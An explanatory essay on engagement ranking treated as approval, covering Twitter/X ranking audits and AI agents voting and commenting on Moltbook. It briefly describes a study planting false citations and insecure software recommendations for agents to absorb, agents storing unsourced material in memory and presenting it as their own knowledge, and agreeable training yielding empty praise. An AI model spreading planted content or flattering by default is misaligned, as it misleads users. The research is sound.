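# Engagement as implicit approval when AI agents curate each other's outputs

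## How a reply or repost comes to count as approval

Social networks, search engines and online shops hold far more material than anyone can read, and most of them decide what to show first based on what earlier readers did. A post that drew many replies appears above one that drew none. Those readers' reactions determine how many other people will see the post, even though nobody asked them whether it was good or true.

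AI programs now filter each other's writing in the same way. Software writes, reads and reacts to the material both on Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are AI agents, and in pipelines where one program selects and condenses what others wrote. Whether this filtering favours sensational or false material depends on what the reactions mean and how the platform uses them.

An agent is a program built on a language model that reads content and posts, replies, votes or retrieves in response, without a person choosing each action. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more broadly as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and take actions to accomplish goals. That would also cover an agent that never reads another agent's writing. Engagement is any recorded reaction to an item: a reply, vote, like, quote, repost or download. Implicit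 approval means treating engagement as a sign that an item is good or true, though nobody asked for that judgement. Engagement ranking orders items by the engagement they have received or that a statistical model predicts they will receive.

Large platforms mostly use predictions. They select for each user the items most likely to make that user click, reply or retweet, as Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, puts it. The social network X published much of its ranking code in 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the last step, which gives each post a score

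$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will perform action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. In the 2023 code a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0 and kept the sum. Li and Gao call the result engagement fungibility: any kind of reaction can make up for the lack of another at a fixed exchange rate, as though all of them were evidence of quality. The code does predict negative feedback as well. But no term in the sum stands for accuracy, and a furious correction has the same weight as a note of thanks, since both are replies.

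### The loop

An agent asks the platform for a list of posts, whose order already reflects earlier reactions. It reads some of them and replies to one. The platform records the reply, and the post's count goes up, or its place in the list, or both. The next agent asks for the list and receives the changed version. On Moltbook, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, explain, feeds come sorted by Hot, New or Top, and agents browse, comment and vote through a programming interface, so the whole cycle can run without a person. (Sorting by New goes by time, and takes the reactions out of the order, though the vote totals may still be on display.)

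A reaction can therefore influence the next reader in two ways. It may change the item's position, which affects what the reader sees. It may also change the popularity count (the visible number of votes, likes, reposts or recommendations), which may sway the reader even when the order stays fixed. An experimenter can remove either effect while keeping the other.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, wrote the route through position down as a model of people reading news. Each item has a popularity score. A click adds 1 to it, and a click followed by a "highlight" (a like or a share) adds $1+\eta$, where the platform chooses $\eta$. Items appear in order of popularity. A reader's chance of clicking on an item depends on whether its stance suits the reader, but Germano and colleagues also multiply the item's appeal by

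$$\beta^{(M-r)/M}$$

for an item in place $r$ out of $M$, with $\beta$ between 1 and 2. With 20 items and $\beta = 1.5$, the item at the top has about 1.47 times the pull of the item at the bottom for a reader who likes them equally. This factor closes the loop. If $\beta$ were 1, the platform could go on counting reactions for ever and they would have no effect on the next reader. The other parameter settles whose reactions matter: the larger $\eta$ is, the more of the ranking passes to those readers who highlight most readily.

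A pipeline can contain the same loop without a feed or votes. Suppose a company has agents write research briefs and puts each brief in a shared store. When a new agent is asked for a brief, it retrieves the documents that earlier briefs on the subject cited most, summarises them and cites them in turn. Its citations go into the store, so those documents rank slightly higher in the next retrieval. The citation works as a repost, and the retrieval order works as a feed. This version is harder to inspect because the trail of sources may disappear. Zhang and colleagues point out that a personal agent can save what it read during background work to its long-term memory without recording the source, and later present it to the user as its own knowledge. The user then sees no citation count or author that might raise suspicion.

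### Asking for a judgement

The alternative is explicit review, in which an agent receives an item and has to answer a question about it, such as "is this accurate?" Recommender system researchers have long made a similar distinction between explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and likes. *Temporal Collaborative Ranking Via Personalized Transformer* (2019) observes that a platform can gather implicit feedback without users noticing.

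The most serious difference is that a reviewer who thinks an item is false has to write that down, while a reader who thinks so can move on and leave the same record as someone who never saw it. *BPR* (2012), a paper on learning rankings from purchases and clicks, describes the same problem in a shop, where a customer who has not bought something may dislike it or may want it later, but the data contain only the positive cases. Downvotes solve this in principle, if readers use them.

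Clicks also depend partly on the order of results, because people click on what a search engine puts at the top. *Query Chains*, an older paper on search engines, therefore doubts that clicks can serve as absolute judgements. It reports a more limited interpretation from Thorsten Joachims: if someone skips the first result and clicks on the second, the first was probably less relevant. This compares two documents on one page, but it doesn't show that the second is any good.

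Platforms infer people's approval from engagement because few users will take the time to rate things. This reason is much weaker for agents, because a platform can ask an agent for its assessment with one more call to the model. Explicit reviews can still be wrong. The reviewing agent may have no means of checking the claim, or it may see the item's popularity count and defer to it, in which case engagement still influences the judgement that was supposed to replace it. But even a wrong review records the agent's judgement of the item, which a reply or repost may not.

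### When the filter favours the sensational or the false

Three conditions together would make engagement ranking favour such content, and make the content itself drift that way:

1. Agents react more often to sensational or false items than to others.
2. Reactions change what other agents see.
3. Authors adapt to what earned reactions.

A small calculation shows the effect of the first two alone. An accurate post draws replies from 2% of the agents that read it, and a vivid false one from 3%. Both start with 5,000 readings. In each later round, the platform divides 10,000 readings between them in proportion to their replies in the previous round.

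| Round | Readings, accurate | Readings, false | Replies, accurate | Replies, false | Ratio of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 80 | 180 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3,077 | 6,923 | 62 | 208 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 7,714 | 46 | 231 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1,649 | 8,351 | 33 | 251 | 7.6 |

The ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, reaching $(3/2)^n$ after $n$ rounds. After five rounds, a difference of one reader in a hundred has become a lead of about 7.6 to 1, even though the posts and the agents' habits have not changed. If agents reply to both posts at the same rate, the ratio stays at 1.

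The false post's lead grows more slowly if exposure follows the running total of replies instead of the last round's. After five rounds it leads by only about 2.5 to 1 in total replies, because the early, nearly even rounds still count. If two posts draw replies at the same rate but one starts with twice the exposure, it keeps twice the exposure. With a few dozen readers instead of thousands, chance will give one post a head start, so a large gap between two posts is not by itself evidence that agents prefer the leader.

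The calculation also counts every reply equally, regardless of why the agent replied. Suppose that a third of the replies to the false post point out that it is false. Without those replies, both posts would be at 2%, so the false post's entire lead comes from agents that tried to correct it.

Ranking a fixed stock of posts can only move attention from one post to another, so authors matter only if the content changes over time. Models differ in whether they study how ranking shifts attention or how authors change what they post. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), for example, focuses on ranking dynamics and treats how users adapt to feedback as a separate, complementary line of research.

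Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, take up the authors' side. In their model each author chooses an amount of quality, $w_{\text{costly}}$, and an amount of what they call gaming tricks, $w_{\text{cheap}}$, such as clickbait headlines or sensationalised language. Both raise engagement; quality benefits the reader and tricks harm the reader. The assumption that drives the model is that tricks are the better bargain. With $c$ for the author's cost and $M$ for engagement,

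$$\frac{\partial c/\partial w_{\text{cheap}}}{\partial c/\partial w_{\text{costly}}} < \frac{\partial M/\partial w_{\text{cheap}}}{\partial M/\partial w_{\text{costly}}}.$$

If a unit of lurid wording takes a tenth as much effort as a unit of careful work and brings in half as much engagement, it yields five times the engagement for the same effort. Lurid wording seems likely to take less effort for agents too, because a language model produces lurid and sober sentences equally easily, whereas checking a fact takes extra steps. The theoretical model also assumes that readers refuse any item that would leave them worse off than reading nothing, which limits this strategy. An agent working through a list of instructions probably doesn't have that option. However, agents can adapt their writing to engagement only if they remember which posts did well or a developer trains the next model on the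 results.

False content can also rise in a ranking when most readers prefer accurate content. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, analyse rankings in which items fall into a few classes and readers differ in which class they like. Suppose 80 of 100 readers want an accurate item and spread themselves evenly over ten of them, so that each item gets 8 clicks. The other 20 readers want a false item, and there is only one, so it gets 20 clicks and goes to the top. Readers who tend to click on whatever is at the top then add to its lead. So the three conditions describe one way to reach a bad outcome, and another requires only that false items be scarce relative to the number of readers who want them.

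### What an agent's reply may mean

A person's reply to a post is some evidence of interest, because it took effort. Li and Gao rely on this when they sort reactions into fast ones (a like or a retweet takes one click, often without reading) and slow ones (a reply requires reading, composing and defending a position). The distinction largely disappears for agents, which write a paragraph nearly as easily as they vote. The weight of 13.5 on replies may have been sensible for people, but among agents it would reward something that takes almost no effort. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) separates passive approval (upvotes) from active engagement (comments). This is useful, but among agents either kind may have causes unrelated to the post.

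The most obvious reason an agent replies or upvotes is that its instructions tell it to. Many agents on Moltbook work from a heartbeat file, a checklist that they fetch from the platform at intervals and carry out step by step. According to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, the platform's instructions told agents that "communities need participation to thrive". Dube and colleagues found directives to "upvote generously" and to put engagement before creation. Researchers also give agents such instructions. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran a checklist about every 20 minutes, and its first step was to check their notifications and reply to any comments on their own posts, regardless of the comments' quality.

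An item's position in the feed can also prompt a reply. An agent told to read the feed and comment may comment on the first item because it comes first.

Training can also make an agent agreeable. Developers commonly finish a language model's training by rewarding answers that people rated highly, and people tend to rate agreeable answers well. An agent built on such a model may praise a post because it usually answers anyone with praise. Dube and colleagues classify the emptiest replies as default-mode completions, which "nominally address the parent but contribute no new information".

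These causes have different effects on the two posts in the example. Replies that follow from an instruction alone should come at the same rate for both, which keeps the ratio at 1, so the filter favours neither post. Replies that follow position preserve or enlarge any existing lead, even one that arose by accident. Agreeableness may raise both rates equally, but it also discourages the downvote or blunt objection that would otherwise have held the false post back. None of the three requires an agent to find the vivid post more interesting. Establishing that agents do requires varying the order of the list and measuring their independent judgement, meaning what they choose when they cannot see what others chose.

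### Measuring "sensational" and "false"

Sensationalism is a property of wording and tone. Researchers can measure it by having people or a language model rate posts, or by running an automatic classifier. Dube and colleagues used a classifier that labels each text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Emotion is only a proxy for sensationalism, since a sincere post about grief is emotional without being sensational, and a sensational headline that withholds the fact the reader wants may register as neutral.

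A tone classifier cannot determine whether a claim is false, because that depends on facts outside the text. Checking each claim by hand is the most direct method, but it is slow, and new posts have no verdict yet. Li and Gao therefore label posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, which is quick but counts every accurate story from a disreputable outlet as misinformation. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting claims they know to be false. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, recommended software versions with known security holes and cited academic papers that do not exist.

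Those invented papers had plausible authors, named venues and realistic identifiers, and they were not lurid. An accurate report of an earthquake may be very alarming. A ranking that favours alarming posts will promote the earthquake report but not the invented citation, so evidence that agents reward strong emotion does not show whether they reward falsehood. To conclude that they do, we would also need evidence that alarming posts on the platform are more often false than dull ones.

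## What engagement ranking favoured among people: the audit of Twitter's feed

Most research on what engagement ranking promotes is about people, and much of it is about Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). The most useful study for this question is an audit from February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its ranking code. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports what the ranking showed people and whether they wanted to see it.

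Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person, because a user whose feed is full of angry tweets might simply follow angry people. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for the user, and covered the page meanwhile so that nobody read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed, which is what a purely chronological feed would have shown. Each user then read both sets, shuffled together, and rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter.

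The table gives the average for the ranked feed minus the average for the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed differ from one another.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.37 |
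| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. For political tweets the figure would be 77%. Expressed sadness and anxiety rose about half as much as anger. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry with the ranked feed, because they assumed that a platform keeps whatever brings people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

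This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured the sensational, at least in the sense of angry tweets. Using GPT-4's labels instead of the readers' own led to the same result. A separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in a chronological one. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison may also understate the effect. If people have already learned that anger earns replies, they post angry tweets that appear in both feeds, so the difference between the feeds leaves out that part of the effect.

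### What users said they wanted

Users only slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, people had stayed on the site longer with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a poor measure of approval for political tweets, because the ranking showed people tweets that held their attention but that they would rather not have seen.

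To test the obvious remedy, Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets they had by users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten best out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between parties than Twitter's own selection.

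Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced hostility almost entirely by removing tweets from their political opponents, including attacks on the users' own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how readers felt about either party afterwards. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. These results come from a pool of twenty tweets per person, half of which engagement ranking had already selected. Civil tweets from opponents may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to choose them.

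So asking people replaced one bias with another. The question, "do you want to see this?", was also narrow. It was about taste, and a user could answer it honestly without caring whether the tweet was true.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, tried to identify which kind of reaction causes the problem. They surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as caring for others or keeping to tradition, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. They then calculated how well the users' ranking of values agreed with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their values (0.30). Posts that the algorithm moved up conflicted slightly with their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats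 than for Republicans.

People's own likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans), probably because people often reply to object. X's 2023 code nonetheless gave replies far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which a user argues with a post, gets more posts like it and argues with those too, but they haven't tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also limited. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in their overall figure, the finding is based on about 65 replies.

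### False stories

The audit did not assess whether the tweets were accurate. The best-known evidence on falsehood comes from an earlier study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had ruled true or false and that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The largest 1% of false retweet chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. Because fact-checkers do not pick stories at random, the researchers also had students label a second sample that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and found the same pattern.

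Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, so most of these retweets were made when the feed was still chronological. False stories spread further because people chose to pass them on, with little help from the ranking. The first of the three conditions, a difference in how often readers react, therefore held before the platform began to amplify it.

People may have shared false stories partly because they were more novel. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories differed more than true ones from the tweets users had seen in the previous two months. Replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true stories expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, though this doesn't prove that the emotions caused the retweets. The researchers also ran their analysis with and without the accounts they had identified as bots. Bots had sped up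 true and false stories equally, so the difference in how the stories spread was due to people.

Later researchers asked whether false rumours also spread in a different pattern from true ones. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that the retweet chains of false rumours lasted about 150 hours on average, against 72 for true ones. They were also larger and had higher "structural virality", meaning that they spread more from person to person and less from one popular account to its followers. But large chains tend to be deeper and longer than small ones, whatever their content. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander compared true and false chains of equal size and found that the differences in shape almost vanished, so the main remaining difference was that false stories spread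 to more people. A slightly higher chance of a retweet at each step is enough to produce this, just as the gap between 2% and 3% was enough in the example of the two posts.

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) connects falsehood with the anger that Twitter's ranking favoured, using experiments and data from Facebook and Twitter. Links to untrustworthy sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, and posts that provoked more outrage were shared more. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first when it outraged them. Together with the audit, these findings make it likely that engagement ranking gave false material some advantage among people. This is still an inference from two sets of results, because outrage also helped trustworthy news spread, and the researchers sorted the posts on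 the platforms by source without checking each claim.

### A single false vote

Visible counts can influence people even when nobody has reacted to the content. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned new comments on a news discussion site to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality cannot explain the results. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a false upvote than an untouched one. By the end of the experiment, the falsely upvoted comments had average scores about 25% higher.

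The false downvote made a further downvote more likely, but it also prompted other readers to upvote the comment, apparently to correct what they saw as an unfair score. These comments ended up doing about as well as the untouched ones.

People therefore followed earlier upvotes but corrected undeserved downvotes. This is a problem for a filter that relies on votes, because a false post that gets an early upvote by accident, or from a friend of its author, keeps some of the lead it gained. The Music Lab experiment had found something similar when people could see how often others had downloaded a song.

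### Experiments on whole feeds

Studies have found mixed results on the separate question of whether a ranked feed changes what people believe. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

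In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed neither. People who found conservative activists through the ranked feed had started following them and kept seeing their posts after the ranking was turned off, so an experiment that only turns ranking off would miss this effect. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switch changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other.

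Gauthier and colleagues also found that the median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological one. News organisations' share of posts fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27% and entertainment's share also rose. Ranking therefore moved attention away from accounts whose business includes checking facts, though these shares don't measure accuracy, since either a news outlet or an activist can be right or wrong.

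Other researchers left the platform's ranking in place and moved particular kinds of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with 1,256 people over ten days, and *Science* published the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in November 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic feeling, such as support for partisan violence, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Pushing such posts down made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more made them about 2.5 degrees colder. People also reported less anger while scrolling in the first case and more in the second, but these differences had gone by the final survey.

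Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), who report in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared. Milli and colleagues point out that studies of that kind do not account for whom users follow. Piccardi and colleagues did find that political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts. A ranking that promotes political posts for that reason would also promote hostile ones, even if hostility itself drew no extra engagement.

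*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. For six months, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Some of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one added items from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Surprisingly, the added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Users also rated their experience slightly worse.

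Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by a fraction of a minute a day, but time on X rose by about a third of a minute. If X's feed had already been the most engaging one possible, none of the alternatives could have increased its use. So a crude formula may be partly responsible for the hostility in a ranked feed, and a platform could remove some of it without losing much use. Still, six months of better ranking changed people very little. The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts is much stronger than the evidence that those posts change what people think.

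### What carries over to agents

A ranking formula works the same way whether people or agents are reacting, but agents may not react for the same reasons people do. Anger holds people's attention and may provoke them to reply before they think. An agent's output may well sound outraged, because models learn from text that outraged people wrote, but the studies of Twitter don't show whether agents reply more often to angry posts than to calm ones. Agents may also have no close equivalent of the gap between what users do and what they say they want. In people, that gap looks like a conflict between impulse and reflection. An agent produces a vote and a considered verdict by the same process, and when the two differ, the cause may be only the wording of the request.

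How new a story seems depends on what the reader remembers. For Twitter's users, a story was new compared with two months of reading. An agent that keeps only its last few sessions may treat an old rumour as new every week, while one with the whole archive in view may find nothing new. The finding on bots also doesn't settle whether AI agents would favour false stories. Most automated accounts on Twitter before 2018 followed simple rules, and a program that reposts anything containing a certain word will treat true and false stories alike. An agent built on a language model processes the content, so its choices could favour either kind.

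Position in the feed may matter more for agents than it does for people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real posts, twenty times over, and let them like, comment, repost or follow. When the researchers inserted two news posts at random places, agents reacted to news about 0.23 times per feed. When the same posts were in first and third place, agents reacted 1.62 times, seven times as often. The agents received the whole feed at once, so they didn't miss lower posts by failing to scroll, as a person might. The experiment used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers compared the effect of adding news with results from people, but not the effect of moving it up. If position alone can multiply reactions by seven, posts in an agent feed could stay on top because they happened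 to start there, even if agents don't prefer sensational posts.

Agents can also introduce errors that a human retweet cannot. A retweet is an exact copy, so a false story on Twitter was usually false from the start. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) had agents with assigned personas rewrite news articles thirty times in succession, and checked each version against ten factual questions about the original. For a crime story, on average about four of the ten answers could no longer be found in the text. Agents in the role of medical experts or investigative journalists lost fewer than two across the articles. The score penalises omitted and invented details equally, so it overstates how much was false. No agent voted or chose which article to pass on, so the facts were lost through rewriting rather than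 ranking.

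## Moltbook: whether agents' votes and comments judge quality

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook at the end of January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that the members are AI agents and people may only watch. Agents post in topic communities, comment, and vote posts up or down. Each account has a karma score, the running total of votes it has received. Anyone can download the posts and their vote totals, so researchers can study how agents react to each other outside an experiment.

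The agents typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working in the background on its owner's computer. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe how they registered one. A program sends the site a name and a short description and gets back a key for posting. The owner then claims the agent by publishing a code on X. Once registered, the agent fetches and follows the heartbeat file every 30 minutes, or every four hours before 5 February. Moltbook can change what thousands of agents do by editing this file.

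Votes determine a post's score, but the score doesn't affect the order of posts for an agent that sorts the feed by New. The checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* has agents request the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interest them, upvote everything they "genuinely find interesting", and follow any agent they have upvoted several times.

On 10 March 2026, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and hired the people behind it for its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026).

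Moltbook is still running but is much less active. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) records that the site had reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments by 29 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, now covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents, up to 6 October. About 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, just after the launch, and the weekly number has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October the site still gained roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

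### The first forty days

Zerhoudi and colleagues made the most detailed study of Moltbook's votes, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They conclude that votes "carry no signal" and that agents comment without responding to what they read.

Zerhoudi and colleagues begin their case about comments with speed. Only 40% of posts received a comment, but the median wait for those that did was 55 seconds. That would be too fast for a person to find a post, read it and write a reply. A language model can do so in a few seconds, as they acknowledge, so the speed shows only that programs wrote the comments.

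They also compared vocabulary and found that the words a comment shared with its post made up less than 4% of all the different words in the two texts. This measure is always low when one text is much shorter than the other. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, six of them also in the post, the overlap is only about 5%, though the comment could still be entirely relevant.

The most direct evidence comes from a program trained to recognise arguments. It classified 65% of comments as having no argumentative connection to what they answered, 34% as supporting it and only 0.01% as contradicting it. The last figure seems too low. De Marzo and colleagues searched comments for words that express disagreement and found at least one under about 36% of the posts they examined. Such a search will also flag some comments that don't disagree, but a difference this large suggests that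 the program, which was trained on human debates, missed many objections. The results are therefore better evidence that many comments were generic than that agents never disagreed.

However, objections had little chance of having any effect. In 91% of threads, the author never came back to reply. Other agents could have upvoted a good correction, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so votes rarely distinguished a correction from the praise around it.

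Downvotes were just as scarce. Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes made up 0.6% of votes, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. In later data from De Marzo and colleagues, they made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 368 upvotes for every downvote. This mostly reflects how rarely agents downvoted anyone, since the average account received about 190 upvotes for every downvote. With so few downvotes, voting could do little to push a false post down. Agents may have downvoted rarely in part because the voting step in the checklist above mentions only upvotes.

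### Whether votes carry a signal

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether upvotes reflect quality by checking which features of a post correlated with its upvotes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with a post's length in words and 0.018 with the presence of a link. Only the number of comments had a noticeable correlation with upvotes, at 0.317.

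This shows that agents did not simply reward long posts or posts with links, but they may still have judged quality, because neither feature measures it. A long post can be padding. Links might have indicated quality if they had led to evidence, but nearly half of all links on the site went to ClawHub, a library of add-on skills for agents, and only 0.18% went to Wikipedia or the research archive arXiv. To find out whether votes reflected accuracy, researchers would need people to check a sample of claims without seeing the vote totals, and then compare the verdicts with the votes.

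Whether a post got any reaction did depend partly on its content. Of posts with ten words or fewer, 17% received some engagement, compared with 85% of posts with 500 words or more. Spam may explain much of this difference. The largest community, m/general, held 63% of all posts, and 64% of those were short strings of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency. These strings made up about 41% of all posts on Moltbook, close to the 46% that received no reaction. If agents mostly ignored the strings, they were filtering out some worthless material, although a simple rule could have done the same.

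The correlation between comments and upvotes has several possible causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which upvotes move a post up the feed, where it gets more upvotes. A post might also get many comments and upvotes because it appeared when many agents were active, or because it was good.

If the loop were strong, agents would mostly meet each other under posts that already had many votes. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at the first time each agent commented on another's post. The post had fewer than ten upvotes in 86% of cases and between 100 and 999 in only 0.5%. Some of this is to be expected because most posts have few upvotes, but it also fits the instruction to read the newest posts and suggests that votes had limited influence on where agents commented. The second condition for a harmful filter, that reactions change what other agents see, may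 therefore have held only weakly for comments.

### Changes to the instructions

To find out why agents commented so much and voted so little, Zerhoudi and colleagues examined Moltbook's instruction files. They recovered 41 old copies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found six changes during the forty days. For each change, they compared activity before and after, usually over seven days on either side.

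| Date (2026) | Change | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible difference |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes, previously every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Such posts there fell by 83% |
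| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a step for upvoting | Daily posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that hard limits and explicit steps change what agents do, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible for programs that work through a list. Their main example is upvoting, which the older instructions recommended but did not make a step. Around 1 March, the new checklist included the instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy."

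The share of comments with at least one upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, or four more comments in every thousand. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as a 10.7% increase, the largest shift in upvoting they observed. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, although the instruction covered posts too. Because agents were writing about half as many posts, the same number of votes should have reached a larger share of them.

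The test was also weak because it covered only four days after the change, which came less than a week after the previous one. The researchers knew only roughly when the new checklist was introduced. They divided their data at 5 March, so some of the "before" days may already have included the checklist, which would hide part of any effect. Later data offer a little more support. De Marzo and colleagues' figures work out at about 3.2 votes per post up to October, against 2.4 upvotes in the first forty days, but a smaller proportion of spam could equally have raised the average.

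The results for hard limits are also less clear than they look. After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, such posts in m/general fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. By these figures, all other posts there must have fallen by about 79%. Since posts of every kind were falling, the ban can account for only a small part of the drop in cryptocurrency promotion.

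The limits on new agents raise a similar problem. Newcomers averaged about 29 comments on their first day before 8 February and about 0.4 afterwards. The new limit allowed 20, so it could have caused a fall this large only if a few very busy accounts had written nearly all the earlier comments. The newcomers had also changed, with almost three times as many arriving in the second week.

Li reports another sign that instructions influenced votes. Moltbook's main instruction file suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its owner with. Posts on those topics averaged 72.9 upvotes, against 17.5 for all others, though both kinds averaged about 23 comments. Agents may have approved of the suggested topics, or recognised them from their own instructions. But the phrase "my human", which the file encouraged, was more common before a shutdown in early February than after it. If posts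 from before the shutdown also tended to have higher vote totals, timing could explain part of the difference.

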